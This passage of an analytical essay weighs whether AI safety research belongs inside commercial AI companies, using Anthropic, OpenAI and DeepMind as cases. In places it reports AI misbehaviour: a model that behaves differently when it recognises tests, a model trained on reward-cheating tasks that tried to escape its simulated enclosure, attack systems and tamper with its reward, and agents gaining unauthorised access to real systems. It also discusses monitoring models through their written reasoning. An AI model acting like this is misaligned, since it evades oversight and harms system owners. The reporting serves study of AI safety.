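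Customers also bear some of the risk when companies learn by releasing models. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that some of a model's capabilities might be discovered only after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) treats this as an admission that the company experiments on the public. Fortune (2025) reports a related complaint from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that OpenAI's post subtly inclines the company to release a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Every release teaches something, so the need to learn can be used to justify almost any release. But OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might restrict these to trusted users or controlled settings.

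The important question for foundational research is whether lessons from today's failures will apply to future systems. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive". Anthropic was more doubtful in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), warning against assuming that the methods that solved present problems will solve future ones. Some problems may arise only when AI understands its own situation well enough to deceive people.

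Developers learn from a failure in use only if they notice it and can recover from it. If a model successfully deceives its users, they won't report it. Experience with current models is therefore most useful for future failures that resemble current ones, such as new kinds of misuse. *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI's earlier statement of the argument, describes, for example, how watching people use the company's models led it to write more nuanced policies against harmful uses. That applied work is valuable, but a theorist can learn little from it about how a much more capable system would generalise.

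Even where the lessons do carry over, the argument shows only that someone should release models and someone should study the results. The researchers need not work for the company that releases the models, provided it gives them its records.

### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic published *Core views* in March 2023, the month it released its model Claude to the public. *Core views* argues for a more distinct place for safety research than Ball does. It divides research into work that makes models more capable, work on methods that make them behave well, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods really succeed. Anthropic says that a method need not have commercial value. It may be too inefficient to sell, or may become useful only when models are more capable. In principle this leaves room for the two-year theory. But in the document Anthropic doesn't promise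 any of the three kinds of research a fixed budget or its own reporting line, so work on such a theory would depend on the continued support of the company's leaders.

The case for doing this research in a company that builds frontier models has four steps:

1. Safety researchers make the fastest progress when they can test their ideas on real AI systems.
2. Small models are not enough, because large ones behave differently in kind.
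3. Renting access to another company's model is not enough either.
4. An organisation that puts safety first must therefore build frontier models itself.

Anthropic accepts that theory has a place, but expects people who work without experiments to spend too long on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. RESI's founders would answer that experiments can find failures but cannot rule them out. Anthropic could be right about speed without resolving that objection.

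It gives several reasons for doing safety research on large models. The worst failures may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's technique for replacing much human feedback with feedback from a model), work only on large models, and researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on them.

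Only some of this work requires the newest model. Testing debate requires a model that can argue well, but last year's best may be good enough. Searching for failures that appear only near human ability does require the most capable model available. Other foundational work doesn't need a large model. One of Anthropic's own examples is a mechanism its researchers found by studying small language models, which seems to account for much of a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The company also planned to deliberately train dangerous tendencies into small models, and ruled out doing the same with any model capable of serious harm.

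Outsiders usually use a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. Anthropic argues in a footnote that it must develop systems internally, because interpretability researchers have to see the computation between request and answer, and other researchers have to retrain the model. This is good reason to think that an API is not enough, but it doesn't show that researchers have to work for the developer, which could let visitors examine and retrain a model on its premises. Those visitors would depend on the developer's permission, though, while a company that built its own model would not.

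Anthropic also says that if alignment is close to impossible, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Resolution's founders left that option open too, and chose to work outside AI companies partly because they thought it would be easier to "yell" from there. Insiders might well have the best evidence, but to sound the alarm they would have to announce that their employer could not safely build the next version of its main product.

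Anthropic's prospectus provides limited evidence of the company's willingness to give bad news. It warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company played down the danger in the filing, with only brief mentions of existential risk. A company can also warn about AI in general with much less harm to itself than it can publish a finding against its own models.

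### From building a model to selling it

Anthropic's early history shows that a company can study a large model without selling it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only after rivals' public models had come closer to it in capability. Investors funded the company during this period. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, and earmarked money for equipment to study increasingly powerful models.

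The $704 million from the two early rounds would now cover about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts that spending at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, so customers now cover a cost that few donors could. Anthropic says in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have, that commercial success allows it to do research on frontier models.

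But much of that computing runs Claude for customers, so part of the cost comes from the sales themselves. Research alone would cost less, though the figures don't show how much less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion, enough to pay for computing at the first-half rate for more than seven years. It could therefore afford to have a few hundred researchers work on things unrelated to the next release.

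That money does not prove that the company could have avoided selling altogether, because investors presumably expected sales. Keeping up with the frontier also takes continued spending. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally that puts Anthropic's agreements to buy computing capacity and equipment at up to $807 billion over ten years, although some are conditional. A company that stopped selling could keep studying the models it had, but it would struggle to build each new generation.

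Safety research therefore depends on commercial sales only if researchers always need the newest model and nobody else will pay for it or lend it to them. Even then, the company would not have to sell the model under study if it sold something else. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, while continuing to sell other models. A company could do the same to give researchers months with a model before its public release. However, the commercial side would be funding the delay and would want an end date.

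Anthropic also acknowledges in *Core views* that research requiring powerful models may speed up the arrival of the dangerous technology it is meant to make safe, while too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. The company later called its position a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier.

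The bet fails if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, or if Anthropic gradually becomes like them. Matuschak found *Core views* unpersuasive on both points in his notes on it, *Anthropic*. He complained that Anthropic never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would gain from moving faster, and never explained why other companies would pay attention to its safety research. Anthropic now answers the question about rivals by describing what it calls a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety. Customers can reward safety they can see, such as a model that doesn't leak their data, but they have much less reason to choose a company because it employs good theorists.

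### Influence from inside

Another argument for doing safety research inside companies is that researchers there can more easily reach the people who decide how to train a model and when to release it. An outside theorist can only publish her results and hope that a developer reads them. If a model starts to behave strangely, a team that includes people who worry about such behaviour is also more likely to take it seriously. Anthropic adds that research alone isn't enough, because someone has to know how to build the latest safety findings into real systems quickly.

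Some evidence supports this argument. The Indian Express reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was racing to meet demand. A company whose leaders cared only about revenue would probably not have done so. But executives made that decision, and it does not show that a researcher with an inconvenient theory could have obtained the same delay.

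Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew a great deal of attention when he resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes the essay as a response to Coxon, though Amodei may have been planning to say something similar anyway. If Coxon did prompt the essay, he did so after leaving, but people listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic. The practical result was limited. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

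Advocates of separation reply that working at an AI company affects a researcher's judgment before she has any effect on the company. Her high salary, her shares and her fondness for her colleagues each make it harder for her to conclude that their work should stop. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion apiece, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. A researcher with $17 million in shares would lose $850,000 if her advice to postpone a release lowered the share price by 5 per cent.

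Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that investors would pressure the company over safety decisions that hurt profits. He also thinks employees and founders could override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and is supposed to protect the company's mission. The seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Amodei responds that Anthropic will take as long as it needs to be confident in a system's safety and will not give in to business pressure. He thinks the money from the listing makes this easier.

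He has a point about individual employees. They could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, and someone who has just received $1.7 million can afford to argue with her manager or resign. Employees may be less afraid to speak out the more of their shares they have already sold.

A company's outlook can also shift as its staff changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Newer employees outnumber the early ones, and the company loses an internal critic each time someone leaves in protest. Opponents of separation can therefore argue that if worried researchers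 refuse to join a company, it will be staffed by people who aren't worried.

Outside organisations also select people for their beliefs. Someone who thinks that ordinary training methods will probably turn out to be safe enough has little reason to join a nonprofit that is looking for an alternative, and its donors have little reason to fund her. Researchers at the nonprofit would be pleased to find a fundamental obstacle to alignment, because it would justify their work, just as people at a company would be pleased to find that there isn't one. A cynic could say that company researchers are optimistic because it lets them take a well-paid job with a clear conscience, or that theorists are pessimistic about the companies because it lets them do the mathematics they enjoy, but neither accusation is evidence about who is right.

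Selection for particular views could be quite strong outside AI companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They may have good reasons, but a newcomer who disagreed with them might find it as awkward to say so as a pessimist would at Anthropic.

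The financial stakes are much larger inside AI companies, since no nonprofit can offer its theorists shares worth millions. But the harm from bias also depends on the job. An overly optimistic executive can release a dangerous model, whereas an overly optimistic theorist can publish a bad proof, which a pessimist elsewhere can check. A theorist's shares do the most harm when they lead her to drop a question that might have produced bad news, because then nobody has anything to check.

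## Whether commercial pressure changes what is studied

Nobody can count the questions that researchers chose not to ask, but comparing published papers can show whether companies neglect subjects that universities study. Strauss and colleagues made this comparison for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They began with 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities included Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

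The researchers found the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half the papers, and then having one of OpenAI's language models judge the rest. A language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories using only their titles and abstracts. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got a share of the credit, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

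On this count, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues put more weight on a search of all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers containing these words made up 4 per cent of the companies' output (67 out of 1,527) and 6 per cent of the universities' (217 out of 3,578). At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers in just over five years, about 26 more than they did.

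The gap also varies a great deal by subject. The table converts the counts into papers per 1,000.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

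Nearly all of the companies' shortfall comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities have medical schools and business schools, so they would probably publish more on medicine and finance even without commercial pressure on companies. Misinformation is harder to explain that way, and a company may well prefer not to publicise how good its product is at producing it. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and faulty code, the companies published at twice the universities' rate. Customers complain about those faults, so commercial pressure can also lead researchers to study a safety problem.

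The other rows are based on very few papers. Companies published six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and universities published 16. None of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Commercial pressure might explain why company researchers did not study addiction, but it does not explain why university researchers didn't study it either.

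Keyword searches are also crude. The medical search used terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The searches also picked up many irrelevant papers, as only 26 per cent of the medical results and 18 per cent of the finance results counted as safety research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, though some discuss persuasion. They also give two totals for each group's output, and using the smaller totals would raise the shares to about 5 and 7 per cent.

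A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't tell research that was never published from research that was never done. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work for competitive reasons. Output also fell at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

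### The companies' interest in alignment

Company papers cluster on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both subjects grew quickly over the period, while ethics and bias became mainly a university subject. This pattern fits poorly with the view that product releases crowd out alignment research. Strauss and colleagues blame commerce for it too, along with the fear of human extinction that motivated many early safety researchers. They think this fear led researchers to focus on the model itself and away from its everyday use.

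Alignment techniques helped make the products of Anthropic and OpenAI successful, which gives some support to the claim that commercial pressure changes what is studied. But if neglect of one subject and enthusiasm for another both count as signs of that pressure, no pattern of papers could count against the claim. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which subjects are profitable.

The alignment category is too broad to show whether foundational work has become more or less common at the companies. It includes work on making AI helpful and functional as well as work on deception and power-seeking, so a technique for getting a chatbot to follow instructions counts the same as a proof that some training method rules out deceit. Sorting the same 1,178 papers again, by whether each one explains or proves something about more than a single model, would show the trend.

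The comparison also assumes that universities choose their subjects independently. Company papers received 78 citations each on average and university papers 22, so a professor who wants to be cited has a reason to study what companies study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* raises this problem for medicine, where studies of commercial influence tend to look only for direct links such as sponsorship and so may miss its effect on researchers whom no company has paid. If companies influence what AI professors study, the gap between 4 and 6 per cent understates the effect of commerce. But academics also influence companies, often by establishing a basic concept that companies later refine.

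### What researchers report

Asking researchers directly might reveal pressure that doesn't show up in their publications. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They wanted to know why so few people in the field run studies with human participants, so the influence of industry comes up only in passing. They recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 71 per cent of survey respondents worked or studied at universities, and only seven respondents and one interviewee worked in industry. The results therefore show much more about how outsiders see AI companies than about what it is like to work in one.

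Several interviewees distrusted company research. A manager at a nonprofit said companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people too readily assume company scientists know best. Others wanted closer cooperation with the companies, because they have very good researchers and data on how large numbers of people use AI.

The interviews give more detail about pressures at universities. One doctoral student cared about AI's effects on society but had an adviser who wanted better benchmark scores, so the student planned to slip the social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher lost a large grant and couldn't afford a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. An interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and described a colleague who wanted to go back to benchmarks because they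 give a good result within months.

In the survey, people rated lack of time as the largest obstacle to human studies (an average of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Commercial pressure wasn't among the obstacles they could rate, so the survey didn't measure how much it matters. But slow and expensive methods could explain why even the universities published so little on persuasion.

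Company research may also have changed since Strauss and colleagues stopped counting in March 2025. Bo and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated until very recently on what AI can do and paid less attention to how people use it. They cite two newer exceptions, a study of the emotional well-being of ChatGPT users and a study of how AI affects people's learning of skills.

Interviews are a weak way to answer this question, even with a better sample. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on their choice of subject. A researcher whose manager has never rejected a proposal may have learned to propose only what the manager will approve.

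### Sponsors and subjects in medicine

Medicine has better evidence because researchers can compare many company-funded studies with many that companies didn't fund. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how companies affect the questions researchers ask. Nineteen of these compared research topics and found that companies favour research on products, processes and activities that can be sold.

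The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives examples from the review. Medical companies pay for studies of drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies prefer to study single nutrients over whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a manufactured product and advertise the product as healthy. Seven of the reviewed articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. According to these documents, companies promoted research that would support their policy positions and protect them in court, and used conferences and committees to interest others in it.

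The remaining ten articles report researchers' own experiences and are the most relevant to the worry about AI theory. Researchers with industry funding tended to shift towards applied work with commercial uses. The money may have changed their interests, or companies may have funded people whose interests were already changing. Researchers had mixed opinions about industry's proper role, which tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

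*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by food companies, which gives an idea of how large the effect can be. About 40 per cent of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. A company that sells sugary drinks gains if people blame obesity on inactivity. But the percentages don't show what an independent funder would have chosen, and studies like this depend on what companies disclose. The University of Sydney reports that in one review of food company research, only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had published enough detail to analyse.

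Researchers know more about how sponsorship affects results than about how it affects what is studied. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies with company sponsors were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

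The sponsored studies did about as well as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Yet their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and his colleagues infer that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks can't detect.

Some of this bias may come from the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials. Most of the trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, which avoided comparison with competing drugs that might have been as good or better. Even a well-run trial of this kind can tell doctors little about what to prescribe. An AI company could likewise test a new safety method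 only against its own previous method and publish a result that is accurate but flattering.

I expect the preference for profitable research topics to carry over to AI, because it only takes a manager who wants a return on a research budget.

The effect may not be the same size in foundational AI research. The figure of 1.27 comes from trials of particular products, where a bad result could reduce the sponsor's sales. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company's test of its own model, which is applied work. Foundational work, such as a theory of how models learn, usually isn't about a particular product.

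AI companies also differ from sugar companies in what they gain from research on harm. A sugar company can't make sugar harmless, so it gains by drawing attention elsewhere. An AI company can make its model behave better and then sell more of it, so it has good reason to study misbehaviour that customers notice. It has less reason to study failures that customers will never see, and least reason to study those that would show it shouldn't build its next model.

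Lisa Bero, who worked on both reviews, wants more money for independent research. She also wants researchers to disclose whether a company encouraged some questions and discouraged others. AI companies could adopt this kind of disclosure without moving anyone to a separate institution.

### An interpretability team changes direction

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had largely turned away from the field's most ambitious goal, completely reverse-engineering a neural network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks problems it considers important for making AGI go well. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. This looks like a move from foundational to applied work at a company that sells AI.

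The team gives several reasons, and now considers the strongest to be that the new approach seems to make a difference. Today's models also show behaviour worth studying that earlier ones didn't, such as hints of scheming. The ambitious approach had disappointed the team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each will match an idea people can recognise. Researchers judged them by how accurately a few components at a time could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools were still useful for discovering things nobody had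 thought to look for.

The favourite example of Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind comes from a competitor, Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025) used the example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that interpretability research needs objective tests connected to definite safety goals.

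The team also gives urgency as a reason. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years and especially values work that would be useful by then. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research without clear milestones easily goes wrong.

None of these reasons is commercial, though people don't always state or notice their commercial reasons. Google DeepMind used to be closer to a pure research laboratory and now also builds Gemini, Google's main AI model. A team there might find it easier to justify its budget by helping to check models before release, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet. But the team also published unflattering results about its own work and urged academics to make the same change, neither of which helps to sell Gemini. Nanda had also changed his mind some time before the announcement. In an interview with the podcaster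 Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said he no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

Critics of the change worry more about its effects than its motives. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on a practical test, only work that passes the test survives, whether or not it explains anything. The same risk follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

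The team has partly anticipated this. It warns against optimising too hard for a proxy task, and it accepts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. It also allows research driven by curiosity, but aims to limit each exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the findings. That limit would be hard for the researcher with the two-year theory, who might have nothing to test until the second year.

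Later events could show which explanation is right. If disappointing results drove the change, interpretability groups with no products should be reaching the same conclusion, and the DeepMind team should return to reverse-engineering if someone else makes it work. If urgency drove it, the team should become more patient whenever it comes to expect AGI later. If commercial pressure drove it, the team's proxy tasks should increasingly focus on faults in the next Gemini model to go on sale.

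For now, disappointment is the most convincing explanation, because the account of failed predictions is detailed. Urgency alone seems insufficient, because Resolution's founders also think superintelligence may be close and they chose to work on theory. The groups might differ because their employers reward different things, but they might equally differ because the DeepMind team had spent a year on a method with disappointing results.

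### Product engineers moved to security

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide push to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

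The move was not a response to the incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, although Anthropic described it in an August post about them. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed the first of the incidents at the end of July.

Product staff moved to safety work, which is nearly the opposite of a manager borrowing a theorist to repair a product. Anthropic also paused most new features, which a company that cared only about next quarter's sales would probably not have done. But the safety work was applied, and Anthropic says the push took priority over research where necessary. It doesn't say whether this displaced any research on general theory.

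Anthropic attributes the push to growing danger. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that older ways of monitoring them no longer sufficed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also names security among the areas where the company must improve quickly, and says that many of its goals will need large efforts across departments. But the push also made commercial sense. A thief who copied Mythos would have taken one of the company's most valuable assets, and business customers care a great deal about reliability and privacy. Since the evidence, the urgency and the commercial incentives all favored the push, we can't tell from this episode which of them Anthropic would follow if they conflicted.

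A freeze in the same month is more informative. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. By spring the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and some let the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Customers would probably never have noticed the faulty tasks, and a month's freeze sets back a company racing its competitors. By its own account, then, Anthropic accepted a delay to address them, although its rush to produce tasks had helped to cause the problem.

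The faulty tasks also led to a discovery about how training generalises. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the tasks that rewarded cheating and then put it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tried to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Learning to cheat at ordinary tasks can apparently make a model more willing to do serious harm, which could matter well beyond the models involved.

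Commercial and safety pressures can therefore lead researchers to a foundational question as well as away from one. But the repairs had a clear end point, because each engineer could go back once her team had met its conditions. Nobody can write such conditions for a theory of why cheating spreads. If Anthropic's next models pass their tests, researchers who want to keep working on the theory will have to explain why they shouldn't move on to the next fault.

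## What happened to safety teams inside AI companies

A company can promise its safety researchers a budget in advance, as OpenAI did in July 2023 when it formed the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. Few protected teams have had such a specific promise, but OpenAI dissolved this one ten months later.

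### The Superalignment team

The team's work was foundational, and it published its first results in December 2023. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the paper's method as a possible way for humans to supervise superintelligent machines. Nobody had such a machine, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the machine. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, labelled examples, often wrongly, and the team trained the far larger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 then did the tasks better than the weaker model, though worse than it would have with correct labels. Customers would have no use for a GPT-4 trained this way, so the experiment was useful only as a small version of a problem that nobody had yet.

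Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, and gave his reasons publicly. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it was closing the team to integrate its members more deeply across the company's research.

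Fortune reported later that month that the team's compute had never come close to 20 per cent, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people, some of whom may have left with grievances, but their account matches what Leike said under his own name. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended the company's safety record in a longer post, but neither man said how much compute the team had received.

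It is hard to say what would have counted as keeping the promise. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, though Transformer describes it as a fifth of the company's total compute. If that total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to a tenth by July 2024 and an eightieth by July 2027. Fortune also found that people disagreed about how to spread the amount over the four years. OpenAI might have owed the team 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team.

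Leike could not enforce such a vague promise. The executives who would have had to hand over the chips also needed them for products, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received or object if that was too little. A promise of a specific number of chips every quarter, with an outsider confirming the deliveries, would have been harder to break.

### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

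In October 2024 OpenAI closed a second group, AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving, partly because so many people at OpenAI now reviewed staff publications that he found it hard to write about every subject he thought important.

According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". People who list OpenAI's lost safety teams usually include Mission Alignment, and some call it an alignment research team, which its misleading name suggests. Closing the team may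 have weakened the mission's influence on the company, but it is almost no evidence of what happened to research on how models learn.

The next change, in July 2026, affected many more researchers. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

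It isn't clear whether the merger helps or hurts foundational work. A research leader may be more willing than a product manager to wait two years for a theory. But she also has to fund other research, including work on making models more capable, and a safety team that reports to her has no separate executive to argue for its share of chips. Dean Ball, who thinks that separate safety teams turn into ignored watchdogs, would presumably approve of the merger. Leike's complaint was about priorities, which a new reporting line doesn't settle.

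In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and called this streamlining. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

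OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, that strong research leaders cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, and that all report to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, senior people each cover one kind of danger, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Neither account makes clear whether Jain can delay a release when three moderate risks add up to a serious one. The team mostly did applied work, testing particular models for particular dangers, so what happened to it tells us more about whether OpenAI releases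 models safely than about whether it still supports theorists.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both studied monitorability, which is whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In a 2025 position paper led by Korbak and Balesni, researchers from several rival companies called this reasoning a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and asked developers to preserve it. The question of whether written reasoning reliably shows what a model will do applies to models in general, and the answer would outlast any one product.

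The subject also involves some of the industry's most valuable secrets. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Such a design might be more capable and harder to supervise. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the change. Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to speak to about it.

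Meanwhile OpenAI was investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July. It let the nonprofit METR examine some of its records and made Korbak the main technical contact. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the analysis, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

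On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

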